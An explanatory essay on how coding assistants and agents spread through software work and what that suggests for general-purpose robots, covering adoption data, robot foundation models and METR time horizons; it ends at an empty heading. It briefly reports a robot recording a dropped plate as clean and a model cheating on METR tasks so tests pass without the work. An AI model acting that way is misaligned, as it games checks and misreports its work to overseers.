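# How economies adopt general-purpose AI tools: what language models in software engineering suggest about robots

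## Background: general-purpose tools and the comparison between coding assistants and robots

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across many industries, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts further inventions by the people who use it. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, may be a recent one. They learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and produce new text, including computer code. Programmers were among the first workers to use them heavily.

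Some roboticists expect machines that do physical work to spread in the same way. Sergey Levine, a professor at UC Berkeley, made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine also co-founded Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for controlling robots, so he has a commercial stake in the question. He compares coding assistants with general-purpose robots. Coding assistants are language-model tools that suggest or write code while a person directs each step. General-purpose robots can take on new tasks after instruction or brief training, without being re-engineered each time.

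### What makes a technology general-purpose

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the three criteria in the definition above: wide use, continuing improvement, and further invention by users. Further invention probably matters most for the economy. Electric motors delivered their full benefit only after firms had redesigned their factories around them. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise attributes the greatest effect of such technologies to the secondary inventions they make possible.

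Whether a technology is general-purpose affects forecasts of productivity growth. An ordinary invention raises productivity growth while firms are adopting it, and the effect fades once everyone who wants it has it. A general-purpose technology keeps restarting that cycle, because each improvement in the core technology opens new uses. For this reason, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, tested whether generative AI (language models and related models that produce images or sound) has the three marks of a general-purpose technology, and found "suggestive evidence" that it does.

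Improvement is the easiest feature of a general-purpose tool to document. By one account, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and a $299 graphics chip from 2024 performs roughly fifty times as many calculations per second as a $349 chip from 2007. The evidence of wide use is more mixed. Half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. In the information sector, where much of the coding happens, 31 per cent of job postings mentioned AI skills in May 2026, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors.

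Baily and colleagues' examples of further invention are the chat window itself, the "copilots" that firms have built into existing software, and the agents that came after them. There is also some evidence of invention by users, though still within software. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports that generative AI leads programmers to try more new libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and to combine libraries in ways that nobody had used before.

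Not everyone accepted at first that language models are a general-purpose technology. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) applied stricter criteria from the economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, which require a single recognisable technology with many uses and many spillovers. It concluded that the models' status was then "hard to assert", partly because they are not one technology and partly because they work best on material that resembles their training data. The concern about how widely they can be applied has weakened as use has spread. The objection that they are not one technology depends on how strictly one defines a single technology, and a strict enough definition would also exclude computers. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, cautiously concluded that generative AI has all three marks of one,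 but warned that productivity gains may take time to appear.

Baily and colleagues cite Bresnahan's later observation that earlier kinds of AI took hold mainly in firms that had been highly digital from their founding, where adopting AI required less reorganisation. Software companies are among the most digital firms, so they are a favourable case, and other industries may well adopt AI more slowly.

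Researchers disagree even about whether the robots already in factories are a general-purpose technology. *The diffusion of industrial robots* describes them as "still far from being a general-purpose technology", because car and electronics makers install a large share of them and small firms rarely have any. Soliman studied nine European countries and concluded that industrial robots already have the core characteristics of one. But those countries use robots intensively, which makes wide use easier to find.

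Neither work concerns general-purpose robots, and it is too early to ask the question about them. Levine told the trade journalist Brian Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that his company's deployments were still experiments. One robot was folding boxes at a chocolate factory across the street, and another was making coffee in the office. A robot that can do many tasks is general-purpose in the sense of being flexible, but it becomes a general-purpose technology only if many industries buy it and then invent things with it.

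### How coding assistants and coding agents work

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes which token is likely to come next. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. During training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its predictions come closer to what follows. A mechanism called attention weighs how relevant each token is to the others, so a name that a programmer defined on line 3 can affect a prediction on line 300. To produce more than one token, the software adds the predicted token to the end of the text and runs the model again.

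Code completion uses this operation almost directly. A programmer types the opening line of a function, such as one named for counting the days between two dates, and the model continues the text. Functions usually do what their names suggest, so the likely continuation is working code or something close to it. The programmer then keeps, edits or deletes it. Levine recalls that early tools got perhaps half of a function right.

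Predicting text can amount to doing a job. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) gives translation as an example. If a text reads "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:", the most likely next words are the Italian translation, so a model that predicts them correctly has translated the sentence. In principle, this works for any task, provided someone can word the text so that only doing the task completes it. However, a model can predict text very well in general and still do badly at a particular task.

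Developers close much of that gap by fine-tuning the model, first on examples of people's instructions and good responses to them, and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. This turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The software passes the whole conversation to the model as one text, and the model's continuation is the reply. A programmer can paste in an error message and ask what caused it, but has to copy code back and forth by hand.

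A coding agent is a language-model system that takes an instruction and completes a whole software task, running and correcting its own work. The user no longer has to copy code and results to and from the model. The software around the model treats some of the model's output as commands, such as opening a file, changing lines or running tests. It executes each command, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. When a test fails, that text includes the failure message, and the model's next output is often an attempted repair. The loop continues until the tests pass or the agent returns the problem to the user.

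Baily and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude Code as an example. Programmers delegate debugging, restructuring and testing to it, and it edits files directly, whereas older tools suggested single lines. The result is often a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project. A programmer using code completion checks every few lines, but one using an agent may check only at the end, after hours of work. Levine's argument relies heavily on the tool's scope, which is the amount and variety of work that a person hands over before checking it.

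### How a robot foundation model works

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that senses itself or its surroundings and has physical effects on the world. This definition doesn't require AI, and the classic factory arm has none. An engineer programs a path, and the arm follows it thousands of times a day. This works because the factory keeps everything else consistent, with each part arriving in the same place at the same angle. If a part is off by a few centimetres, an arm without sensors will miss it. Repeating a motion so exactly also takes precise, sturdy hardware. A robot that uses a camera to correct its movements as it goes can work with less precise and sturdy hardware, as Levine pointed out to Patel.

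GAO's *On the Horizon*, a 2026 report from the audit office of the US Congress, explains how such a robot might work using the example of someone telling it to bring a cup of coffee from a table. One design links several models in sequence. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, identifies the cup and the glass of soda beside it. A language model breaks the task into steps, and another module moves the arm. But a step such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how hard to grip, so the cup may slip. Passing information between modules also takes time, and someone may have taken the cup away before the robot finishes.

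The alternative is a vision-language-action model, which handles perception, planning and movement in a single network. It repeatedly takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, so if the cup moves, the next output reflects its new position. Such a model is a robot foundation model when its developers train it on data from many robots and tasks and intend for others to adapt it to new ones.

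Physical Intelligence built π0 from Gemma, an open language model from Google of the same kind that chatbots use. It added two parts to Gemma. A vision encoder converts camera images into numbers that the language model can process, and an "action expert" produces the motor commands. Before the action expert produces a movement, the model can write out an intermediate step in words. Given "clean up the kitchen", for example, it might first write a line about picking up a dish. The action expert has to be a separate module because movements are continuous and change many times a second, so tokens represent them poorly. Like many image generators, it starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes, in this case into a smooth motion.

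Levine told Heater that the model outputs a fixed-length list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled. For a simpler robot, the software fills the unused places with zeros. No one specifies which robot the model is controlling, so it has to infer this from the camera images.

Robot training follows the same pattern as language model training. Developers first train a model on a large, varied collection of recordings, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for a particular job. Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while the system logs camera footage and motor movements. The model learns to reproduce those movements. Once it has learned the basic ones, people can also correct it in words. A reviewer watches a video of the robot and writes what the intermediate step should have been, such as picking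 up the towel and leaving the plate.

To explain to Heater why it helps to train on many robots when a customer has only one, Levine described an experiment from about a year before his company began. He and his colleagues asked 33 other laboratories for their data, trained one model on all of it, and sent the model back to a few of them to compare with their own systems. On average, the model's success rate was 50 per cent better. The tasks were simple academic ones (routing a cable, putting objects in drawers), and Levine cites the experiment as a reason for founding his company. However, the laboratories ran the comparisons themselves, against systems they had spent a long time tuning.

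The resulting abilities are real but uneven. GAO reports that recent models have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms whose layout they did not have in advance. In a 2026 interview, The Peterman Pod's *Current State of Humanoid Robotics, China & Future Predictions*, Levine recalled a laundry robot that accidentally pulled two shirts from the hamper, untangled them, put one back and folded the other, which nobody watching had expected. Another robot made espresso for 13 hours and wiped up its own spills, although a person gave it a new command about every five minutes. A third, which was washing plates and keeping a written tally, dropped a plate on the floor, rolled over it, which hid it from the cameras, and recorded it as clean.

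Robot models also start with far less data than language models. Stanford Emerging Technology Review compares the 15 trillion tokens behind one of Meta's language models with roughly a million episodes in the largest robot collection it lists, where an episode is the full record of one attempt at a task. Tokens and episodes don't convert into each other, so the size of the gap is hard to state. Levine instead compared his company's data with the collections that developers use for models of images and text, and estimated that his company had ten to a hundred times less. Developers could train language models on decades of writing that was already on the internet, but no comparable archive of robot movements exists.

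### Levine's argument

Levine made his case to Patel over several answers. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers release useful tools before the tools are complete. AI assistants reached the public this way, and a robot can too, once it does one job that people want done.
2. People hand over more work as a tool becomes more competent. Coding assistants went from finishing a function to drafting most of a simple pull request, and a robot might go from making the coffee to running the coffee shop.
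3. At first, a person working with the tool does better than either would alone.
4. Use generates the data that developers need to improve the tool.
5. Robots share these features with coding assistants.

Therefore robots will spread gradually, from narrow supervised tasks outward.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that robots resemble coding assistants in these respects, because the rest could be true of software without applying to robots. Levine offered a few reasons for this claim. Mistakes in physical work are often easy to see, as with a badly folded T-shirt, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. Many physical mistakes are also easy to fix. And a person working alongside a robot wants the job to succeed, so they have good reason to give it hints and corrections, which also serve as training data.

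He has since qualified the comparison. When The Peterman Pod asked him what the most likely cause would be if robots failed to arrive within the decade, he named reliability. He said that even the first version of ChatGPT was useful because people could reword a request until they got what they wanted. A robot delivers its full value only when it works without supervision, he said, and having a person retry every task is "almost antithetical" to the point of owning one. This weakens two of the premises. If a robot must be quite reliable before anyone wants it, there is less room to release it unfinished, and the period when a person and a robot work together may be worth less to the customer than it was with code.

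The conclusion also leaves open how quickly robots will spread from narrow tasks, which could take four years or forty. Levine's median estimate for a robot that can run a household is about five years, but it rests on his judgement of the remaining research problems. The five premises would still hold if he were wrong about those problems. The pace depends heavily on where developers begin. In the same later interview, he said robots could start sooner in structured workplaces but would gather less varied data there than in private homes, where safety requirements would be much higher.

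One of Patel's two doubts was about revenue. Language models already seemed able to do a great deal of office work, yet in September 2025 he put the combined revenue of the companies selling them at $20–30 billion a year, about a thousandth of the $30–40 trillion for knowledge work as a whole. If software that seemed so capable brought in so little revenue, capable robots might also make little difference for years. Levine replied that language models are good only within a certain scope, which widens every year, and that robots would follow the same course, with people becoming more productive as the scope widens. Patel was not satisfied with "more productive", since gloves make a worker more productive too. He asked whether robots would be doing a thousandth of physical work in five years, and Levine declined to name a share.

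Patel's other doubt came from self-driving cars. Google began its project in 2009, and Patel remembered watching demonstrations as a teenager of a car driving itself to a Taco Bell and back. More than a decade passed before such cars carried passengers in any number. He thought that a convincing household robot in five years might likewise need another ten years of work. Levine answered that machine perception is far better than it was in 2009, and that a robot can recover from many of its mistakes in a way that a car cannot. He said these were reasons to think 2025 was a better year to start than 2009, not that robotics was easier than driving.

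## What counts as adoption, and how far coding tools and robots have come

When Patel and Levine discussed revenue, Patel judged language models by what customers pay for them, and Levine by how much work people hand over to them. Both are fair measures of how far a tool has spread, but a tool can look widespread by one and marginal by the other.

### Five measures of adoption

People who write about adoption usually mean one of five things. Access means someone could use the tool, for instance because their employer pays for it. Any use means they have used it at least once in a given period, and regular use means they use it every week or every day. Share of output is the fraction of finished work that came from the tool. Spending is the amount customers pay for it.

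Far more people can have access to a tool than use it. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July 2026. Of these, 79 per cent had heard of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that anyone can buy, but 21 per cent used it at work. Even inside one company, people may ignore a tool until someone shows them how to use it. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports that the job-search company Indeed raised AI use from 25 to 97 per cent with a training course, without requiring anyone to use the tools.

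Trying a tool is also different from relying on it. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 2,361 popular projects on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. Each had received at least one pull request from a coding agent between May and July 2025, so all of them count as adopters by the loosest measure. But the typical project received only one or two in those three months, and in 42 per cent of the projects, fewer than one contributor in twenty helped handle these requests.

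Measures of adoption based on output and on spending can differ just as widely. DX, which sells software that measures programmers' work, has data from more than 500 companies. In the second quarter of 2026, developers at those companies estimated that AI wrote about half of their code. The median company spent about $44,000 on AI that quarter, up from about $1,500 three quarters earlier. The $44,000 is roughly the cost of employing one well-paid American programmer for three months.

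This bears on Patel's doubt. Competition may keep prices well below what a tool is worth to buyers, so low revenue is fairly weak evidence that the tool does little. High revenue is better evidence that it does something, since most firms eventually stop paying for software that doesn't help them.

### From code completion to agents

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, initially a code-completion tool, in June 2021 and put it on general sale in June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat assistant, in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. *Who is using AI to code?* reports that the share of AI-written code on GitHub jumped after the Copilot preview, ChatGPT and GPT-4, each of which either improved the models or made them easier to access.

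Coding agents came later. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (*Agentic Much?*, 2026) looked for traces of agents in public projects and found so few from 2024 that they excluded that year from their analysis. Use grew quickly from March 2025, as products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex reached programmers.

By the middle of 2026, 90 per cent of professional developers in the JetBrains survey used agents at work at least weekly, and 68 per cent used them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, and developers who answer surveys about their tools may be keener on them than most, though the company reweighted the answers to allow for familiarity with its products. Even if the true shares are much lower, the gap between software development and other work is large. Baily and colleagues report that 13 per cent of American workers in general used AI daily in late 2025.

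Developers also changed products quickly. Claude Code's share of developers rose from 18 per cent in January 2026 to 39 per cent by the summer, and Codex's rose from 3 to 16 per cent. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, fell from 18 to 12 per cent, and Copilot fell from 29 to 21 per cent over a year. Copilot's fall did not mean that developers were giving up AI tools. A programmer can switch tools in an afternoon, which helps explain how a better product can double its share in six months. Switching is harder for a firm that has bought a robot and rearranged a workplace around it.

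### How much code AI wrote before agents

Code completion usually leaves no label on the finished code, so in the early years nobody could count its output directly. In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Simone Daniotti and three colleagues got around this by training a program, called a classifier, to distinguish functions written by AI from functions written by people. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

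To train the classifier, the researchers took human-written Python functions from 2018, before capable models existed, and added some later ones from collections they knew to be human. For AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Both functions in a pair did much the same job, so the classifier had to learn how people and models write differently rather than rely on differences in subject.

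In the preprint of *Who is using AI to code?*, the classifier scored 0.964 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) on functions it had not seen in training. Given one AI-written function and one human-written function, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to come from AI about 96 times in 100.

The researchers then ran the classifier on more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes to a project) by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions by American developers at the end of 2024. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the work, puts the American share in 2022 at about 5 per cent. It also gives shares for France (24 per cent), Germany (23), India (20), Russia (15) and China (12). The Chinese figure may be misleading, because many Chinese programmers use a rival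 site, Gitee, and the data end before DeepSeek released its best-known models, which gave those programmers a strong domestic alternative.

To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared each developer's work in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less, and adjusted for trends that affected everyone. At the American level of use, with AI writing more than 25 per cent of functions, developers made only 3.6 per cent more commits per quarter.

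A few things could reconcile those numbers. Most of the AI-written functions probably replaced functions that people would have written anyway, and the time saved may have gone into checking them or into work that never appears on GitHub. Commits are also a crude measure, since a commit may fix a spelling mistake or add a whole feature. The classifier's errors probably also push the estimate down. On the other hand, the researchers did not design the comparison to isolate cause and effect. Developers may use more AI in quarters when they have more to do, which would push the estimate up.

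Before the tools existed, any function that the classifier flagged as AI-written was a false alarm. The researchers found that these false alarms did not predict how much a developer produced, which makes a purely statistical accident less likely. The size of the effect is less certain. The preprint, which used a different sample, put it at 2.4 per cent.

Output rose significantly only among experienced developers. Less experienced developers had adopted AI more heavily by the usual measures, using it for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for experienced ones. Complexity Science Hub values the overall effect at $23–38 billion a year in the United States, which is 3.6 per cent of the $637 billion to $1.06 trillion that employers there pay in wages for programming tasks. This estimate assumes that public Python projects are typical of programming in general.

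### Agents on GitHub

Agents are easier to count because they often leave traces. Many projects contain an instruction file for them, and some agents are listed as co-authors of the changes they make. Robbes and colleagues compiled nearly 200 such traces for 63 agents. On 21 February 2026, they searched for them in 128,018 active GitHub projects with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. They checked samples of about 400 results by hand and found very few clear mistakes.

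Files or settings pointed to an agent in 12 per cent of the projects. Another 10 per cent showed no such files or settings but had at least one commit with signs of an agent. Together these give the study's lower estimate, 22.2 per cent of projects.

Their upper estimate allows for projects that leave no trace, since programmers can switch the signatures off. Only 61 per cent of projects with agent files also had a commit that showed an agent's involvement, so the search of commits seems to miss about four in ten projects that use agents. If it misses the same fraction of projects without files, the total rises to 28.7 per cent. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. It assumes that people who hide one kind of trace behave like people who don't.

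These figures count any use, but some projects used agents much more than others. Among projects that had agent files and at least ten commits since adopting them, 27 per cent had no commits with visible agent involvement. In 18 per cent, agents contributed to at least a fifth of the commits.

The sample may also understate adoption across GitHub, because Robbes and colleagues drew up their list of projects in August 2025, so it leaves out newer projects, and newer projects use agents most. Of the youngest tenth in the sample, about a year old or less, 26 per cent had agent files, compared with 8 per cent of the oldest tenth. Projects with more code were about twice as likely to have agent files as the smallest ones, although people often say that agents suit small, new projects.

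Counting pull requests gives a different result, because busy projects contribute far more of them than quiet ones. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that more than 40 per cent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March. The number of agent-drafted requests grew about sixfold over the same six months, to 110 million.

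GitHub treats the 40 per cent as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect, and simple arithmetic supports that. If the 110 million pull requests with a detected agent were a little over 40 per cent of the September total, that total was around 270 million, which leaves about 160 million without one. The same calculation for March leaves about 90 million. People are unlikely to have started writing so many more pull requests by hand in six months, just as agents became popular. Some of the increase may come from new users or simpler automated programs, but a good part of it probably comes from agents that GitHub did not recognise.

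More established projects have adopted coding agents more slowly. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories of critical open-source software, public code that many other programs depend on. Agents co-authored 10 per cent of pull requests in these repositories in May 2026, up from 2 per cent the previous October. The figure for all of GitHub, which includes experiments and personal projects where mistakes matter less, had reached 17 per cent by March. The growth rates are similar, so critical projects may be following the same path some months behind.

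### How much merged code AI writes now

A pull request that began with an agent may contain plenty of human work by the time someone merges it, and many requests are never merged. The newest broad figure for finished code comes from DX, which puts AI's share at 52.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The notes to DX's podcast episode *AI in engineering* describe the 2026 figure as more than half of merged code.

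The number comes from asking developers, though, not from inspecting the code. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) defines the category as code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", and says the answers are best read as estimates of how much coding work people delegate. Developers may overstate their use if they think managers want to see it, or understate it if agents work unattended. DX has also published two figures for the first quarter of 2026, 27.4 per cent and 34 per cent. Either would mean a steep rise by the second quarter, but the gap between them suggests that the 52.7 per cent figure is less precise than its decimal place implies. DX's customers are companies that already pay to measure programmers' productivity, and they may adopt new tools sooner than others.

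Other figures are hard to compare with it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports two. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do, and on average they estimated the share at 42 per cent for 2025. Sonar's question included code that AI had "significantly assisted", a looser standard than DX's, and Google builds its own models.

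AI's share of the code can also exceed its share of the useful work, because a model may take 70 lines to do what a person would do in 40. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, which it attributes to AI's wordier style. The best estimate for late 2026 is that AI writes about half of the code at companies like DX's customers, which probably overstates its share of what the code accomplishes.

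### Robots by the same measures

Public data on robots mostly cover shipments, which show that someone acquired a machine but not how often it is used. The most complete counts are of humanoids, robots with a roughly human body plan. These counts are an imperfect stand-in for general-purpose robots because they include machines that may only perform a fixed dance and leave out others, such as a pair of arms on a wheeled base, that may be able to learn many jobs.

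The market-research company IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Research and education, performances and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres took 69 per cent of them, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台*, 2026). The robots in data-collection centres record training examples, so they are being used to develop the technology and are not yet doing a job.

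That leaves about 31 per cent, or fewer than 8,000 robots, for factories, shops, warehouses, tourism and homes. Even this overstates the number at work, because manufacturers and customers are only testing many of the factory and warehouse robots, and the home robots are small, cheap models for teaching children or keeping people company. Still, the mix is changing. Research, exhibition and data-collection uses made up 83.8 per cent of shipments in 2025.

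Other organisations counted the same six months and got very different totals. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a fourth, from a Chinese industry committee.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Whose robots |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | All makers |
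| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | All makers |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | All makers |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | More than 40,000 | Shipped by China |

The highest count is more than twice the lowest, even though it leaves out most of the world. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. Whoever does the counting has to decide whether a robot with wheels is a humanoid, whether a knee-high one sold as a toy is, and whether a robot counts as shipped when its maker sends it to its own data-collection centre. The Chinese totals also come from industry bodies, which have some interest in reporting a large number.

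But a consistently wider definition can't be the whole explanation, because IDC counted fewer robots than Counterpoint in 2025 and more in 2026. IDC's growth rate of 432 per cent implies about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025, and Counterpoint's rate of nearly 300 per cent implies about 5,500. The trackers may be relying on different information from the manufacturers. ChinaTechNews says AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese, together hold about three-quarters of the market. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives AgiBot alone more than 8,600 units, so a different estimate for that company could shift the world total by thousands.

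China's share of humanoid robot shipments also depends on how they are counted. IDC puts it at 77.9 per cent, counting robots shipped within the Chinese market. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) counts robots by manufacturer, wherever they were shipped. The two figures are compatible if Chinese firms also make most of the humanoids that other countries buy.

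None of these disagreements matters much for the share of output. If a billion people do mainly physical jobs, the thousandth of physical work that Patel asked about would require about a million robots, each as productive as one full-time worker. Even if the roughly 8,000 humanoids that went to workplaces and homes in the first half of 2026 all worked full time at a human pace, they would do less than a hundredth of that work. Robots can work longer hours than people, and these are only half a year's shipments, but neither fact makes up the difference.

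### Revenue

Patel's figure of $20–30 billion a year for language-model companies is already out of date. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, puts business spending on AI coding tools alone in 2026 above that range. Two companies took 70 per cent of it, or about $24 billion, which is roughly what Patel attributed to the whole industry, for all uses of its models, a little over a year earlier.

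The fraction that Patel found so small, about a thousandth, has also grown, at least in programming. The $34 billion is 3 to 5 per cent of Complexity Science Hub's estimate of American wages for programming tasks. The spending presumably covers other countries too, so the true fraction is lower. But even if the world's programming wages were three times America's, it would be at least 1 per cent, ten times Patel's figure. This supports Levine's reply that revenue would grow as the tools became able to do a wider range of work, though only for the kind of work where they are strongest.

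IDC valued the worldwide humanoid robot market at a little over $740 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would be worth about $1.5 billion for the year, less than a twentieth of business spending on coding tools. The market's value grew more slowly than the number of robots, which means the average price fell by about a fifth.

The comparison probably overstates robot adoption. Companies pay for coding tools monthly and can cancel when the tools stop being useful, so continued spending is some evidence that they help. A robot's full price counts on the day it ships, even if the robot then goes unused. Because more than two-thirds of humanoids went to research, education, exhibitions and data collection, much of the $740 million came from buyers who wanted to study, display or train robots, and very little of it can have been payment for physical work. Physical Intelligence,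 Levine's company, reportedly had no revenue in October 2026, which fits his description of its deployments as experiments.

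## How much work is handed over, and what errors cost

When Levine answered Patel, he had in mind scope, meaning how much work people hand over before checking it. Shipments and revenue don't measure this. In programming, scope has grown a great deal in five years. In 2021, users of GitHub's Copilot mostly accepted or rejected a few lines at a time. Programmers later handed over whole functions and then, by the time Levine spoke to Patel in September 2025, most of a simple pull request. By late 2026, agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

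People choose how much work to hand over, though, and a cautious user may give a capable tool very little. Nobody has a good record of how much programmers delegate at a time. The length of task that models can complete is much better documented, and it roughly limits how much it makes sense to delegate.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and uses their times to estimate how long each task takes a person. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. The curve has roughly this form:

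P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of h.

The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

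OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to emptysqua.re's review of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper itself put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's newest measurements appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the main results, which are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

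The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than the estimate of a week. METR's previous set of 228 tasks had only five that take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The new set has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

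Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Increasing the length of tasks AI can do from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs, which is a bigger problem for anyone deciding what to delegate. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the result. METR also times people who are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" may take an experienced employee much less time. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains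 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Faisal adds that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model fell clearly below it a year earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. Faisal gives Naam's real-world horizons at 80 per cent success as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

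Part of that gap probably arises because researchers at those companies ask for work that is harder to specify than a typical software task. Naam also had to extrapolate the METR figures from another index of model ability. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that a working week on METR's tasks corresponds to much less time on an employee's ordinary tasks. Programmers hand over long tasks anyway, because a tool that often fails can still be worth using if its failures are easy to find and discard.

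### Why programmers could hand over more

Programmers had easy ways to find and undo mistakes long before language models. They write automated tests, which run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Version control stores every earlier state of a project, so an agent can work on a separate copy and its user can discard all the changes. A second programmer usually reviews the changes before merging them, though this can create a queue. Many companies then release new code to a small share of users first and withdraw it if something breaks.

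A person gains by delegating a task when

S > C + uL

where S is the value of the time saved, after subtracting the time spent giving instructions and repairing the mistakes that come to light. C is the cost of checking, u is the chance that an error gets past the check, and L is what such an error costs.

Suppose an agent saves a programmer 60 minutes on a task, and checking its work takes 15. One time in 50, a fault gets through and takes ten hours to fix, which averages 12 minutes per task. Delegating therefore takes 27 minutes and saves 60. If the same fault would reach customers and take 100 hours to deal with, the average rises to 120 minutes and the programmer should do the work by hand. Better tests could make delegating worthwhile again, even with the same model. If a fault gets through only one time in 200, the average falls to 30 minutes and the total, including checking, to 45.

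This largely explains why scope could widen so quickly in programming. Better models raised S and lowered u, while existing tests and version control kept C and L low. The same reasoning explains why scope varies within a single company, which may let an agent change an internal chart freely but allow it to do almost nothing to the payment system.

Knowing which tasks a model fails at helps too. METR found that an agent based on GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third. If failures are also concentrated in particular tasks in ordinary work, programmers can learn which ones to do themselves.

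Tests offer less protection when a model can pass them without doing the work. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. A programmer who checked only whether the tests passed would also be counting cheating as success. Neither tests nor saved copies can undo an email that an agent has sent to the wrong customer.

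### How many robots one person can support

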